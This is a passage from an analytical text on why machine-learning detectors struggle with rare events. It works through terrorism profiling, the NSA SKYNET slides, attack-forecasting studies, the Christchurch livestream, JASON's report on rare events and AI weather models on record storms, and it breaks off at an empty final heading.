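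Profiling by group produces many false alarms and misses many terrorists. McKendrick calculates from British data on Islamist terrorism that a male convert to Islam has a less than 0.03% chance of being convicted of terrorism, and that more than 90% of convicted terrorists are not male converts. A detector that flagged every male convert would therefore have a precision below 0.03% and a sensitivity below 10%. McKendrick thinks that models of behaviour could do better, but accepts that sufficient accuracy may be impossible.

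Rarity also makes a detector's sensitivity hard to check. A country of 100 million with three new terrorists a year would need ten years to collect 30 cases. If a detector caught 29 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 83% to 99.9%, and the earliest cases would by then be ten years old.

### The SKYNET slides

Agencies rarely publish error rates for this kind of search. The main exception is SKYNET, the National Security Agency (NSA) program that searched Pakistani phone records for couriers. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces 20 leaked slides by the agency's analysts, dated 5 June 2012. The analysts started with seven phones belonging to known al-Qaeda couriers and looked for others with similar patterns of use and travel. They searched every phone seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million phones.

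To test a detector, the analysts withheld each courier's phone in turn, trained on the other six, and checked how highly the withheld phone scored compared with 100,000 phones chosen at random. They assumed that the random phones were harmless. They then set the threshold so that the detector missed half the couriers, and measured the false-positive rate there. They also applied some of the detectors to all 55 million phones and counted how many of the 500 highest-scoring ones were "tasked", meaning that the agency was already targeting them for surveillance. The results table is easiest to read in ACLU's *SKYNET*, a cleaner copy of the same slides. The column of implied false alarms is a calculation from its rates:

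| Method | False-positive rate, half of couriers missed | Implied false alarms in 55 million | Tasked phones in top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 27,500,000 | 0.64 expected |
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% | 11,000,000 | – |
| Random forest, seven couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest, more training phones | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

A random forest model combines the votes of many decision trees. The extra training phones came from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", and the analysts kept only phones with "interesting" travel patterns.

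Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also gives the figure of 99,000. McKendrick gives about 15,000 false alarms for the best version, but she applies the 0.008% rate to Pakistan's entire population of nearly 200 million. The analysts scored 55 million phones, so 4,400 is the better estimate.

The slides do not give the number of couriers in the pool, which is needed to calculate precision. If there were 100, a detector that caught half would find 50. At the 0.18% rate, about one flag in 2,000 would be real, and at 0.008%, about one in 90. If the improvement between the two versions is genuine, it is large.

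These rates may be unreliable. With only seven couriers, "half" means three or four phones, and a threshold that catches half of these seven could catch a very different share of other couriers. A rate of 0.008% is eight of the 100,000 random phones. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* quotes the data scientist Patrick Ball, who called the methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how the agency trained the model. Jim Treinen, a security researcher quoted in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, also warned that such a small training set could make the results look too good.

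The top-500 count is a more practical test, because it uses the full pool and a number of phones that analysts could examine. Finding 21 tasked phones is about 33 times better than chance. The analysts took this as a hopeful sign that the detector was working "in the wild". But a tasked phone doesn't necessarily belong to a courier, and the other 479 could belong to undiscovered couriers or be false alarms. The agency could only find out which by investigating them.

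On one of the slides, the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, a journalist who worked for the broadcaster Al Jazeera. A journalist who meets militants may well travel much as their couriers do. The slide also includes his number in TIDE, a US government database of known or suspected terrorists. A test that took its labels from this database would have counted him as a correct detection, although being listed does not show that he carried messages for anyone.

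The slides show that a false-positive rate of 0.18% is far too high for a pool of 55 million, where it would produce 99,000 false alarms, but they contain no evidence about what the NSA did with the results. The analysts described their findings as preliminary, wrote that "much remains" to be done, and did not mention drone strikes or any other action against the owners of the phones. Privacy International's headline suggests that the program may have killed thousands of innocent people, while SC Magazine's article argues that it probably did not. As Popular Science points out, outsiders don't know whether the agency refined the method, abandoned it or used it.

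### Forecasting attacks by place and week

Terrorist attacks are less rare among places than terrorists are among people, and public data allow large-scale tests of attack forecasts. In *Predicting non-state terrorism worldwide*, Python, Bender and colleagues (2021) divided the inhabited areas of countries with recorded attacks into 26,551 cells, each half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude. They followed these cells for 795 weeks from 2002 to 2016, which gave 21,108,045 cell-weeks. They adapted the Global Terrorism Database to a definition of terrorism centred on attacks against civilians, and labelled each cell-week by whether the adapted data recorded an attack.

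They gave their models 34 inputs. Twenty described fairly stable conditions, such as population density, roads, altitude, national income and the brightness of lights at night, and the other 14 covered earlier attacks, including how long ago the last one had occurred in the cell. They built separate models for each of 13 world regions, trained them on earlier years and tested them on later ones, from 2012 to 2016. This is the right way to split data in which one week affects the next.

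In every region, the best model had a good AUROC, between 0.81 and 0.97. The AUPRC, which depends on precision, varied much more:

| Regions | AUPRC of the leading models |
|---|---|
| Rarest attacks: North America, Central America and the Caribbean, Central Asia, East Asia, Australasia and Oceania | 0.2% to 2% |
| Most frequent attacks: Middle East and North Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia | 17% to 51% |

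The AUROC doesn't show this difference because it doesn't depend on the base rate. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the cell-weeks with an attack and wrongly flags 5% of those without one. In Central Asia, where attacks occurred in 0.022% of cell-weeks, about one flag in 285 would be real. In a region where attacks occurred in 5% of cell-weeks, nearly half the flags would be real, even though the detector's AUROC could be the same in both regions.

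Python and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the AUROC. In their summary, they claim accurate prediction only for regions where terrorism is relatively common. They also report that all their models did poorly on the Brier skill score, which tests the forecast probabilities themselves, in the regions where attacks are rarest. But they consider the AUPRC fairly high even where attacks are rare, because they compare it with the base rate, which is the score expected from random guessing. In Central Asia, their best model's AUPRC was about 63 times that baseline but still only 1.4%, which is very low for a precision.

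### Knowing where but not when

A forecaster can get a good score by knowing which places are dangerous, without knowing anything about when attacks will happen. Krieg, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting terrorist attacks in the United States using localized news data*, raise this objection to Python and colleagues' models. Population density and national income hardly change from week to week, so only the records of recent attacks could help the models tell one week from another. When researchers score a whole region at once, the models get credit for ranking violent places above peaceful ones.

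To illustrate this, Krieg and colleagues invented a rule for the United States that predicts an attack every day in California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington, and never anywhere else. They report an AUROC of 0.733 and an AUPRC of 0.468, compared with 0.5 and 0.003 for guessing. Because the rule makes the same predictions every day, an AUPRC of 0.468 would be extraordinarily high.

Those scores are inconsistent with the paper's data, which cover 51 states (counting Washington, D.C.) for 1,413 days. That makes 72,063 state-days, of which 208 had an attack. The five states account for 97 of those attack-days, so the rule's sensitivity is 97/208, or 46.6%. But the rule raises an alarm on all 7,065 state-days in the five states, and 6,968 of those alarms are false, or 9.7% of the 71,855 state-days without an attack.

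The formula used earlier for scoring X-rays by hospital alone then gives an AUROC of

$$\frac{0.466 + 0.903}{2} \approx 0.685.$$

For the AUPRC, the rule catches the first 46.6% of attack-days at a precision of 97/7,065, or 1.37%. It cannot rank the remaining state-days, so catching the other 53.4% means flagging everything, at a precision equal to the base rate of 0.29%. Weighting each precision by its share of the attack-days gives

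$$0.466 \times 0.0137 + 0.534 \times 0.0029 \approx 0.008.$$

The published scores appear to rest on the assumption that the rule has no false alarms. The first calculation gives 0.733 with a false-positive rate of zero, and the second gives 0.468 with a precision of 1 on the flagged days. Both match the published figures exactly. A rule with those scores would have to flag only the 97 days on which the five states were attacked, which would be possible only if the attack dates were already known.

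The objection to pooled AUROCs still holds after the correction. A rule that uses no information about timing still gets 0.685 when all the states are scored together, and exactly 0.5 within any one state. The chest X-ray detectors had a similar advantage on pooled images. Some of the 0.81 to 0.97 AUROC that Python and colleagues report could come from identifying which cells are dangerous.

The example no longer supports the objection to the AUPRC, since 0.008 is less than three times the score for random guessing. But a finer map can score higher. Suppose half of a region's attacks occur in 1% of its cells. A rule that flags those cells every week has a precision of 50 times the base rate and an AUPRC of about 25 times the base rate. A fixed map might therefore achieve a large part of the 63-fold gain in Central Asia.

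Python and colleagues compared their models with simpler ones that used only past attacks, and in most regions the fuller models predicted better. The extra inputs therefore helped, but most of them describe places, so the result does not show that the models were better at timing. The most important input overall was the time since the last attack, which does change from week to week, but the next five were population density, lights at night, roads, economic output and travel time to a city. A clearer test would compare each model with a map of how often every cell had been attacked in the past, or score the weeks within each cell separately.

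Krieg and colleagues took the second approach with their own model. For each state and day, they computed 862 features from news coverage, such as the number of reports about a theme and their average tone. They then predicted whether the state would have an attack, using only news from earlier days. They tested each of the five states with the most attacks separately, and in four of them the best model had an AUROC of at least 0.667. That figure is lower than any of the regional scores in Python and colleagues' study, but prediction within a single state is harder because differences between states, such as California having more attacks than Vermont, can't improve the score.

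An AUROC of 0.667 is clearly better than chance but of little use to a police force. California had 24 attack-days in the 1,413 days. If the scores for attack-days and quiet days follow bell curves of equal spread, a model with this AUROC and a threshold that flags a tenth of the quiet days would catch about 6 of the 24 attack-days and raise about 139 false alarms. On a day with an alarm, the chance of an attack would be 4% instead of the usual 1.7%, and the alarm would not indicate where in California to look.

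A model can score well in tests without being able to forecast attacks. In *Spatial intensity modelling of ISIS-related attacks using random forest regression*, Abewardhana, Lakmali and Genovese (2026) modelled about 8,000 attacks by Islamic State between 2012 and 2019. Their model accounted for 84% of the variation in how heavily different places were attacked. But it estimated the total number of attacks in each small grid cell over the whole period, and its inputs included the coordinates. All attacks in a cell had the same answer, so when the researchers tested the model on a randomly withheld fifth of the attacks, it could often infer the answer from nearby attacks in the training data. The data also included no places without attacks, so the study could not measure false alarms. The researchers state that their approach is meant for exploring past patterns and is unsuitable for real-time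 prediction.

### Detectors as a first filter

Supporters of these tools can accept this arithmetic and still defend them. McKendrick argues that a model's output should never count as proof and should only direct the attention of people, who might then find evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), Subrahmanian and Daniel Byman expect AI to strengthen counterterrorism tools while increasing the risks of surveillance. *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026), an article about their study in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that intelligence agencies already use machine learning to sift large volumes of data and predict possible targets, places and times of attack. Low precision may be acceptable if a flag only leads to a quick check by a person.

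This defence works well for the extremist posts. The detector flags about 200,000 of the 10 million posts. At 30 seconds each, reading them would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a month for ten reviewers. Suppose the reviewers confirm 95% of the extremist posts and wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 90 extremist posts and 2,000 harmless ones. If a second group of reviewers checks those with the same error rates, 86 extremist posts and 20 harmless ones remain. Precision is then 81%, compared with one real flag in 2,100 before the reviews, and the reviewers have wrongly dismissed nine of the extremist posts that the detector caught.

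The calculation assumes that each check makes its mistakes independently of the one before. But a news report that the software misclassifies because it shows a banned group's flag may also mislead a hurried reviewer. If the first reviewers wrongly confirmed 20% of the harmless posts they saw, 40,000 of them would remain instead of 2,000.

In the country of 100 million, the same defence would require a ten-minute check on each of the million people flagged. That would take 167,000 hours, or the work of about 100 analysts for a year, which a large agency could provide. If the check had a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it would leave about three terrorists and 10,000 innocent people. If each of them then needed a week's investigation, the agency would need about 235 more analysts.

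The work might be feasible, but a reviewer who can find out what a post contains by reading it has no comparable way to find out whether a sympathiser will one day attack somebody. The later checks would probably rely on much the same indicators as the detector, so the assumption that their mistakes are independent is least plausible here, where the agency most needs it to hold. Officials would also examine the private lives of a million innocent people every year. McKendrick accepts that a system would probably be disproportionate if its high false-positive rate forced people to scrutinise an unreasonable number of those flagged.

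The defence is stronger when the agency starts with a smaller pool. McKendrick mentions that before the 2017 Manchester bombing, an experimental algorithm had flagged the bomber as deserving closer investigation. A single success does not show how many other people the algorithm flagged. Suppose an agency has files on 20,000 people, five of whom will attack. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag four or five of the attackers and about 200 other people, so about one flag in 45 would be real. Starting with a smaller pool improves precision far more than any likely improvement to the model could.

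The false-positive rate would probably be higher in such a pool, because people with files resemble terrorists more than the general public does. At a rate of 10%, there would be 2,000 false alarms, and about one flag in 445 would be real. The agency would need to measure the rate on people from the pool. Wall suggests another limited pool, applicants to the armed forces, whom officials already vet by searching their names online one at a time.

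A flag is also wasted if nobody follows it up. In 2013, two men murdered the British soldier Lee Rigby. A social media company that used AI, among other methods, to find terrorist accounts had already closed 11 accounts linked to one of the killers. McKendrick reports that one of these accounts contained an exchange that a parliamentary committee called the single piece of evidence that could have prevented the attack. The company closed the account but did not bring the exchange to anyone who could act on it.

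McKendrick's best argument is that agencies already select people to search and investigate, and those methods have false positives too, though perhaps nobody counts them. She imagines an airport where a model halves the number of passengers searched. If officers currently search 20,000 of every million passengers, and a model finds just as many dangerous people by selecting 10,000, then 10,000 fewer innocent people are searched, even though almost everyone the model selects is innocent. An agency could make this comparison only if it measured its current method as carefully as the new one.

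### Patrols and the 63-fold gain

Another advantage of forecasting places is that a mistaken patrol does less harm than a mistaken investigation. Even a forecast with low precision might help police decide where to go, so its improvement over chance may matter more than its precision.

A Central Asian region with 1,000 cells and a base rate of 0.022% would have about 11 cell-weeks with an attack each year. As a rough approximation, we can use the AUPRC of 1.4% as a model's precision when it catches half of them. Police would need to cover about 410 cell-weeks a year, or eight cells each week, to be present for five or six attacks. If they chose eight cells at random each week, they would expect to be present for about one attack every 11 years.

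That benefit is real but smaller than it looks. A cell at that latitude covers roughly 2,400 square kilometres, nearly the size of Luxembourg, so an officer in the right cell could still be far from the attack. About 71 of every 72 patrols would find nothing. Police forces also do not choose their patrols at random. If half the attacks occur in ten cells that local officers could name from memory, they can already get much of the gain without a model. The useful figure would be the improvement over the patrols the police would otherwise make.

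The case for patrols is much better in the worst-hit regions, where the AUPRC reached 51%. About half the warnings there might be right at a useful level of sensitivity. Police in these regions also have more attacks they can use to check whether the model still works.

### When misses cost more than false alarms

A missed attack can kill hundreds of people, while a false alarm may only waste an officer's afternoon. On this view, it is a mistake to judge a detector by its precision, because the two kinds of error are so unequal. Acting on a flag is worthwhile if

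$$\text{precision} \times B > C,$$

where $B$ is the benefit of acting on a true target and $C$ is the average cost of acting on a flag, including the harm to people wrongly flagged.

At a precision of one in 337,000, the benefit of investigating a terrorist would have to be at least 337,000 times the cost of investigating one flag. Suppose an attack does $1 billion of harm and investigating a terrorist always prevents one. The agency could then justify spending up to about $3,000 on each flag. If investigations prevented only one attack in ten, the limit would be about $300. That might pay for a short desk check but probably not a proper investigation, and the limit also has to cover any harm to innocent people. Some low-precision systems are still worth using. McKendrick reports that New York's network of 3,000 cameras and other sensors had identified several suspicious packages, all of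 them false alarms. Checking so few packages is worthwhile if one might someday contain a bomb.

False alarms can also cause misses. Suppose the agency in the country of 100 million can properly investigate only 1,000 people a year. If it picks them at random from the million people flagged, each terrorist has about a one in 1,000 chance of being investigated. With a detector that has 99% sensitivity, the agency would find one terrorist about every 337 years. Investigating the people with the highest scores first should work better, but only if the detector can still rank people accurately within the flagged group, where the innocent people are those who most resemble terrorists.

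The fact that a missed extremist post is worse than a false alarm is also a poor reason to keep lowering the threshold. In the test of 1,000 posts, the lower threshold caught 15 more extremist posts and raised 50 more false alarms, which many people would accept. On 10 million posts with a base rate of one in 100,000, the same change would catch three more extremist posts and raise a million more false alarms.

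## Events with few precedents or none

The calculations above assumed that a detector's sensitivity was known. Measuring it requires real targets, and the attacks that governments fear most may have few past cases or none. People often call such attacks black swans and conclude that machine learning can't help with them. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by the term.

### Three meanings of "black swan"

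Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, popularised the term "black swan" in his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. By his definition, nothing in the past convincingly pointed to the event, its impact is extreme, and people afterwards invent explanations that make it look predictable. Whether an event qualifies depends on what the observer knows. Taleb's example is a turkey that a farmer feeds every day for a thousand days. Its slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher. A detector is in the turkey's position because it bases its predictions on its training data, just as the turkey bases its expectations on those thousand days.

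Andre Python, who led the worldwide study of attack forecasts, uses the term "black swan" more loosely. In Zhejiang University's *Interpretable machine learning predicts terrorism worldwide* (2021), he describes black swans as virtually impossible to predict and as occurring only once over a very long period. A bombing in a district that last had one thirty years ago would fit this description, even though people there could imagine it happening.

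At least three different cases go by the name:

| Case | Example | What the training data contain | What a model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare event that recurs | A car bomb in a city that has one every few years | A few examples | Learn from them, with wide uncertainty |
| An extreme of a known kind | An attack that kills far more people than any before it | Smaller examples | Extrapolate, if small and large events have the same causes |
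| A kind of event never recorded | The first terrorist use of a nuclear weapon | Nothing | At most, register that something is unusual |

Taleb's definition fits the last row best. He uses "gray swans" for extremes that a model can allow for. Weather researchers use the term more strictly. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) defines a gray swan as an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example.

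When events recur often enough, a model can learn a good deal about their timing. Wang, Wang and Li (2023), in *Modeling Terror Attacks with Self-Exciting Point Processes*, modelled attacks in the United States, Turkey and the Philippines, which had between 2,896 and 6,916 each from 1970 to 2017. In their model, the expected rate of attacks at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_0(t) + \sum_{t_i < t} Y(t - t_i),$$

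where $\lambda_0$ is a background rate and each earlier attack, at time $t_i$, adds a contribution $Y$ that fades. In the version of the American model that uses daily data, the contribution falls to about 37% of its starting value in 48 days. In a country with no past attacks, the sum is empty. The background rate doesn't help either, because Wang and colleagues estimate it from past attacks too.

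### Learning and testing with few positives

Suppose a collection has a million cases, ten of which are targets. Detectors that produce probabilities usually train on the log loss, which is $-\ln p$ for a target with score $p$ and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a harmless case. If every score starts at 0.5, each case adds 0.69 to the loss and the total is about 693,000, of which the ten targets contribute about seven. The quickest way to lower the loss is to lower every score. If the detector gives every case a score of 0.00001, the total falls to about 125. The loss is then 99.98% lower, but the detector has not learned any difference between targets and harmless cases.

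Most of the remaining 125 comes from the targets, so the algorithm can still reduce it by learning to recognize them. But it usually processes the data in small batches and adjusts the weights after each one. With batches of 1,000 examples, at least 990 of the 1,000 batches contain no target and so provide no example of what one looks like.

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) named the problem of learning from rare events. Crashes are so rare that most driving data contain very little information about them, and they become rarer as cars get safer. The number of cases needed to estimate an event's rate grows in proportion to its rarity. If an event has probability $p$, an estimate of its rate from $n$ random cases has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{np}$. Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 events, which means ten million cases when the event occurs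 once in 100,000.

Developers can give each target more weight in the loss or repeat the targets many times in the training data. Sun and colleagues note that weighting can help with rare events in the training set. It does not supply new ones. If ten terrorists each count 100,000 times, training pushes the detector harder to fit whatever those ten have in common, including coincidences.

Having few targets also makes the test uninformative. Suppose a detector finds five of ten known targets. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the sensitivity $s$ at which a detector would find five or more only 2.5% of the time:

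$$\sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k} s^k (1-s)^{10-k} = 0.025.$$

The solution is about 19%, and by symmetry the upper end is about 81%, so the detector might catch as few as one target in five or as many as four in five. With 50 found out of 100, the interval would run from 40% to 60%.

Comparing detectors on ten targets is also difficult. Suppose one detector finds five of them and another finds the same five and three more. Their measured sensitivities are 50% and 80%, but if the two were equally good, the three cases on which they disagree would all favour the same detector a quarter of the time. All of these figures also depend on the ten targets being a random sample of those the detector will be used to find, and known terrorists may not be such a sample.

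### The hurricane experiment

Terrorism data contain very few of the largest attacks, which makes it hard to test whether a model trained only on smaller attacks can generalize to larger ones. Weather records contain many more extremes, so researchers can remove the worst storms, train a model on the rest and test it on storms like those they removed.

Sun and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. Feeding each prediction back in produces a forecast several days long. The training data were a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. Meteorologists grade hurricanes from Category 1 to Category 5, the strongest, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres. Sun and colleagues deleted from the training data every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics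 fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all the storms of Category 3 and above.

This removed a quarter of the data, so a worse forecast might have resulted from less training data. As a control, they made another training set of the same size by deleting snapshots at random while keeping all the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights, then ran the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting conditions for each storm.

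The model trained on the full data and the control both forecast these storms fairly well, but predicted them to be somewhat too weak. The restricted model, trained without strong tropical storms, failed. When its forecasts began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, it predicted some strengthening for about a day, then a levelling off, with the pressure barely going below 980 hPa. When they began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, it predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the 255 forecasts from the full-data model reached Category 5, which in this data means a pressure below 970 hPa, while none from the restricted model went below 980 hPa.

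The usual scores did not reveal this, because all three versions did about equally well on global weather, on weaker storms and on the paths of the strong ones. Nothing in the restricted model's output showed that its forecasts for the strong storms were unreliable. In a later summary of the work, Sun and colleagues describe the model as confidently predicting mild conditions when a catastrophe is approaching.

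The restricted model's training data still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help it forecast hurricanes with equally low pressures. Those storms get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while hurricanes get theirs from heat released by condensing water vapour, so the relation between pressure and wind differs.

Training on the same kind of storm from another place did help. Sun and colleagues trained two more versions of the model, one without the strong storms of the western Pacific and one without those of the North Atlantic. When tested on Category 5 storms from the basin whose strong storms had been removed, both versions predicted that every storm would intensify, and many of the forecasts went well below 970 hPa. The version without strong western Pacific storms did about as well as the full model on three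 of the 13 storms there. It still did worse overall, perhaps because it had fewer strong storms to learn from. About half of the storms removed in the main experiment were from the western Pacific.

The experiment tested one fairly old model, FourCastNet, on one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because it needed relatively little computing power to train, though each of the 25 runs still took about a week on four high-end processors. They conjecture that other weather models have the same weakness, because those models learn in much the same way.

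### Later tests on record weather

Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI weather models with a leading physics-based one on heat, cold and wind that broke local records. The AI models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to the models, arguing that this pattern would appear even if the forecasts were ideal. Suppose the best possible forecast for each of many days is a bell curve centred on 41°C with a standard deviation of one degree. A model that has to give a single number will forecast 41°C. It will therefore be at least two degrees too low on every day that reaches 43°C, and at least three degrees too low on every day that reaches 44°C.

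They therefore tested four newer AI systems that produce a range of possible outcomes. Using records set in 2022, they scored every forecast, including those for days without a record, so that false alarms counted as well as misses. The AI systems beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every lead time and margin. Their advantage grew with the margin for heat, partly because the physics-based system predicted too many extreme records, but shrank with the margin for wind.

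These results are compatible with the hurricane experiment, because a temperature that breaks the record in one place may be ordinary in another, and the models were trained on data from the whole world. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that two AI models forecast a 2024 rainfall in Dubai up to eight days ahead, even though it was about twice the highest figure for the region in the training data. A later paper by Sun's group attributes this to similar events elsewhere in the data, just as storms in one ocean helped with forecasting storms in another.

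AI hurricane forecasts also handle common conditions better than rare ones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared AI systems with the physics-based ensemble on the storms of 2025. The best AI system located the storm more accurately than the ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, but it tended to underestimate the strongest winds. Sun and colleagues point out that a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that blow all the time. Every day of training data is therefore relevant to predicting the path, while only data from strong storms can help a model predict their strongest winds.

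A model can handle an event with no local precedent if the data include events elsewhere that work the same way. Physicists can usually identify such weather events. It is much harder to tell whether bombings in two countries work the same way, and no equation exists to settle the question.

### The Christchurch livestream

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and killed 51 people. He broadcast the first attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes from a helmet camera. Facebook's software did not flag the video. A user first reported it 29 minutes after the broadcast began, 12 minutes after it ended.

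Facebook explained the failure five days later in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019). Its detectors needed many thousands of examples of each type of content. Facebook had enough examples of nudity, terrorist propaganda and graphic violence in general, but very few videos like this one. False alarms were also a problem, because footage of a shooting from the gunman's viewpoint looks a lot like a video game, and many people stream games. Facebook said that if the software flagged thousands of those streams, reviewers might miss the real attack.

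The explanation is plausible, although the company had an interest in presenting its failure as unavoidable and outsiders could not inspect the detectors. Shootings and violent videos were not new, but a live broadcast of a massacre from the killer's viewpoint was close to unprecedented, and the large stock of other violent footage evidently did not prepare the detector for it.

Once Facebook had the video, it could look for copies, which is far easier than recognising a new attack. In the first 24 hours, it removed about 1.5 million copies, more than 1.2 million of which it blocked at upload. Almost 300,000 were still posted, although the software now had an exact example of what to find. Facebook had to identify more than 800 visually distinct versions. Two months later, it also began to suspend people from live video after a single serious violation of its rules, a measure that doesn't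 depend on recognising an attack.

### What JASON said could not be validated

Ten years earlier, the US Department of Defense had commissioned a study from JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the American government, on whether models could anticipate catastrophic terrorism such as an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. The study, *Rare Events* (2009), concludes that nobody can validate a predictive model of a rare event that has not occurred, and that nobody should rely on an unvalidated model.

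JASON argued that researchers validate a model by comparing its predictions with what happens, so they cannot validate one for an event that has never happened and may happen only once. Even if the model were correct, they would not know until the attack, when it would be too late to use it. JASON also rejected the suggestion that the danger was urgent enough to justify suspending normal scientific standards and rushing models into service.

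JASON advised modeling smaller parts of the problem that researchers can test. A model might try to identify terrorist cells without predicting what any of them will do, because there are enough cells to check it against. For biological attacks, JASON proposed collecting data on hoaxes, purchases of restricted materials and failed attempts, and testing whether these are related to the small attacks that succeed. A model that predicts small events could help predict large ones, but only if researchers specify how the two are connected and if both have similar causes. JASON conceded that researchers might never learn that this assumption was wrong, for the same reason that they can't validate a model of the rare event itself.

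Researchers can partly get around this by building the model without the largest events on record and then testing it on them, as Sun and colleagues did with storms. The test can reveal that a method fails to extrapolate. A pass is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the method would have coped with the last extreme, and the next one may not be similar.

### The odds of an attack as large as 9/11

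JASON's own example of a testable approach is to estimate how often attacks of each size occur. Earthquakes follow a rule of this sort, and American officials use it in assessing earthquake risk although nobody can predict individual earthquakes. Clauset and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 9,101 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2006. The probability that a deadly attack kills at least $x$ people is roughly

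$$P(X \ge x) = \frac{C}{\alpha - 1}\, x^{-(\alpha-1)},$$

which is called a power law. The exponent $\alpha$ was 2.38, and JASON read $C = 2.17$ off the published graph. An attack that kills at least ten times as many people is then about 24 times as rare. Under a bell curve, very large attacks would be rarer by an astronomical factor.

The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people in this data. The formula gives

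$$P(X \ge 2749) = \frac{2.17}{1.38} \times 2749^{-1.38} \approx 0.000028,$$

or about one deadly attack in 35,000. Among 9,101 attacks, the expected number of that size is 0.257. If attacks are independent, the probability of at least one is

$$1 - e^{-0.257} \approx 23\%.$$

So an attack of this size was unlikely in those 38 years but still plausible. For the following decade, JASON assumed 2,400 deadly attacks, which gives an expected 0.068 attacks of this size and about a 7% chance of at least one.

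This estimate depends heavily on the exponent. In JASON's fit, about 6.6% of deadly attacks kill ten or more people. If that share stays fixed, the probability for the decade rises to 17% with an exponent of 2.2 and falls to 2% with an exponent of 2.6. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) accounted for this uncertainty by refitting the tail to many random resamples of the data and trying several shapes of curve. They put the probability of at least one attack of this size since 1968 at between 11% and 35%. The result held when they used only data up to 1998, so it did not depend on fitting the curve to the attack they wanted to explain.

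JASON concludes that Taleb was wrong to call an attack on the scale of 9/11 fundamentally unforeseeable. That is fair for the number of deaths, but the curve does not cover the method of flying hijacked airliners into buildings. In the terms of the table above, the death toll was an extreme of a known kind, while the method was much closer to something never recorded. JASON also accepts much of Taleb's case. A nuclear attack would be a new kind of event, and its true probability could be much higher than an estimate from the curve.

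The forecast is also almost impossible to check. No attack of that size occurred in the following ten years, but the chance of that was 93% if the 7% forecast was right and 99% if the true probability was 1%, so the outcome barely distinguishes between the two. Researchers can test the curve on smaller attacks, as JASON recommends, but they must partly assume that it holds for the largest ones. They must also assume that attacks continue at the same rate. A government could use such an estimate to decide how much to spend on emergency hospitals or insurance, but not to decide which city to guard or when.

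### The 2,037 new locations

*Understanding the dynamics of terrorism events with multiple-discipline datasets and machine learning* (Ding, Ge and colleagues, 2017) appears to go further by predicting attacks in places with no recent history of them. It reports that its model successfully predicted 2,037 locations that were attacked in 2015 but not between 1970 and 2014. If so, precedents might matter less than the discussion above suggests.

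The researchers divided the world's land into cells of 0.1 degrees, about 11 kilometres across at the equator, and described each by 12 factors, including population density, lights at night, climate and distance to a navigable river. A cell counted as high-risk if an attack there had caused casualties by 2014. They took all 7,985 high-risk cells with complete data, added an equal number of other cells at random, and trained models on three-quarters of the combined set. On the remaining quarter, the best model had an AUROC of 0.976. They then used it to map risk worldwide, and 96.6% of the attacks in 2015 fell in the high-risk areas.

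That figure is a sensitivity, and a map can raise its sensitivity by marking more of the world as high-risk. Ding and colleagues count the attacks inside the high-risk areas but do not report how many high-risk cells had no attack. The land they cover contains well over a million cells. If the map wrongly marked 7% of the cells that had no attack in 2015, a hypothetical rate consistent with the AUROC, at least 70,000 marked cells would be false positives. The 2,037 successes would then be less than 3% of the marked cells without a previous attack.

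Most of the random comparison cells were probably also easy to reject, because much of the world's land is desert, forest or tundra. A model can score well on such cells by learning that attacks happen where people live. Population density was the most important of the 12 factors. Latitude and longitude came next, so the model could also learn which parts of the world had seen attacks.

Here too, an attack in a "new" location may have close precedents. If a bomb goes off in one suburb of Baghdad after years of attacks in the next, its grid cell may have no earlier attacks, but the bombing is still a recurring event that has moved a few kilometres. To show that the model can predict more than attacks like this, Ding and colleagues would have to compare it with a simple rule, such as marking every populated cell within 50 kilometres of an earlier attack, and report the new locations that only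 the model found.

Like the fixed rule for the five American states, the map shows where attacks are likely but not when. Ding and colleagues report success rates of 96.0% for 2013 and 94.7% for 2014, but the training labels include attacks from those years, and they describe no separate model trained only on earlier years. They also note that the 2016 attacks in Nice, Brussels, Orlando, Würzburg and Munich all fell in high-risk areas, but four of these cities are in western Europe, much of which the map marks as high-risk. The French police could tell without a model that Nice was a possible target, and the map could not have predicted a lorry attack on the seafront on Bastille Day.

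### Making up the missing examples

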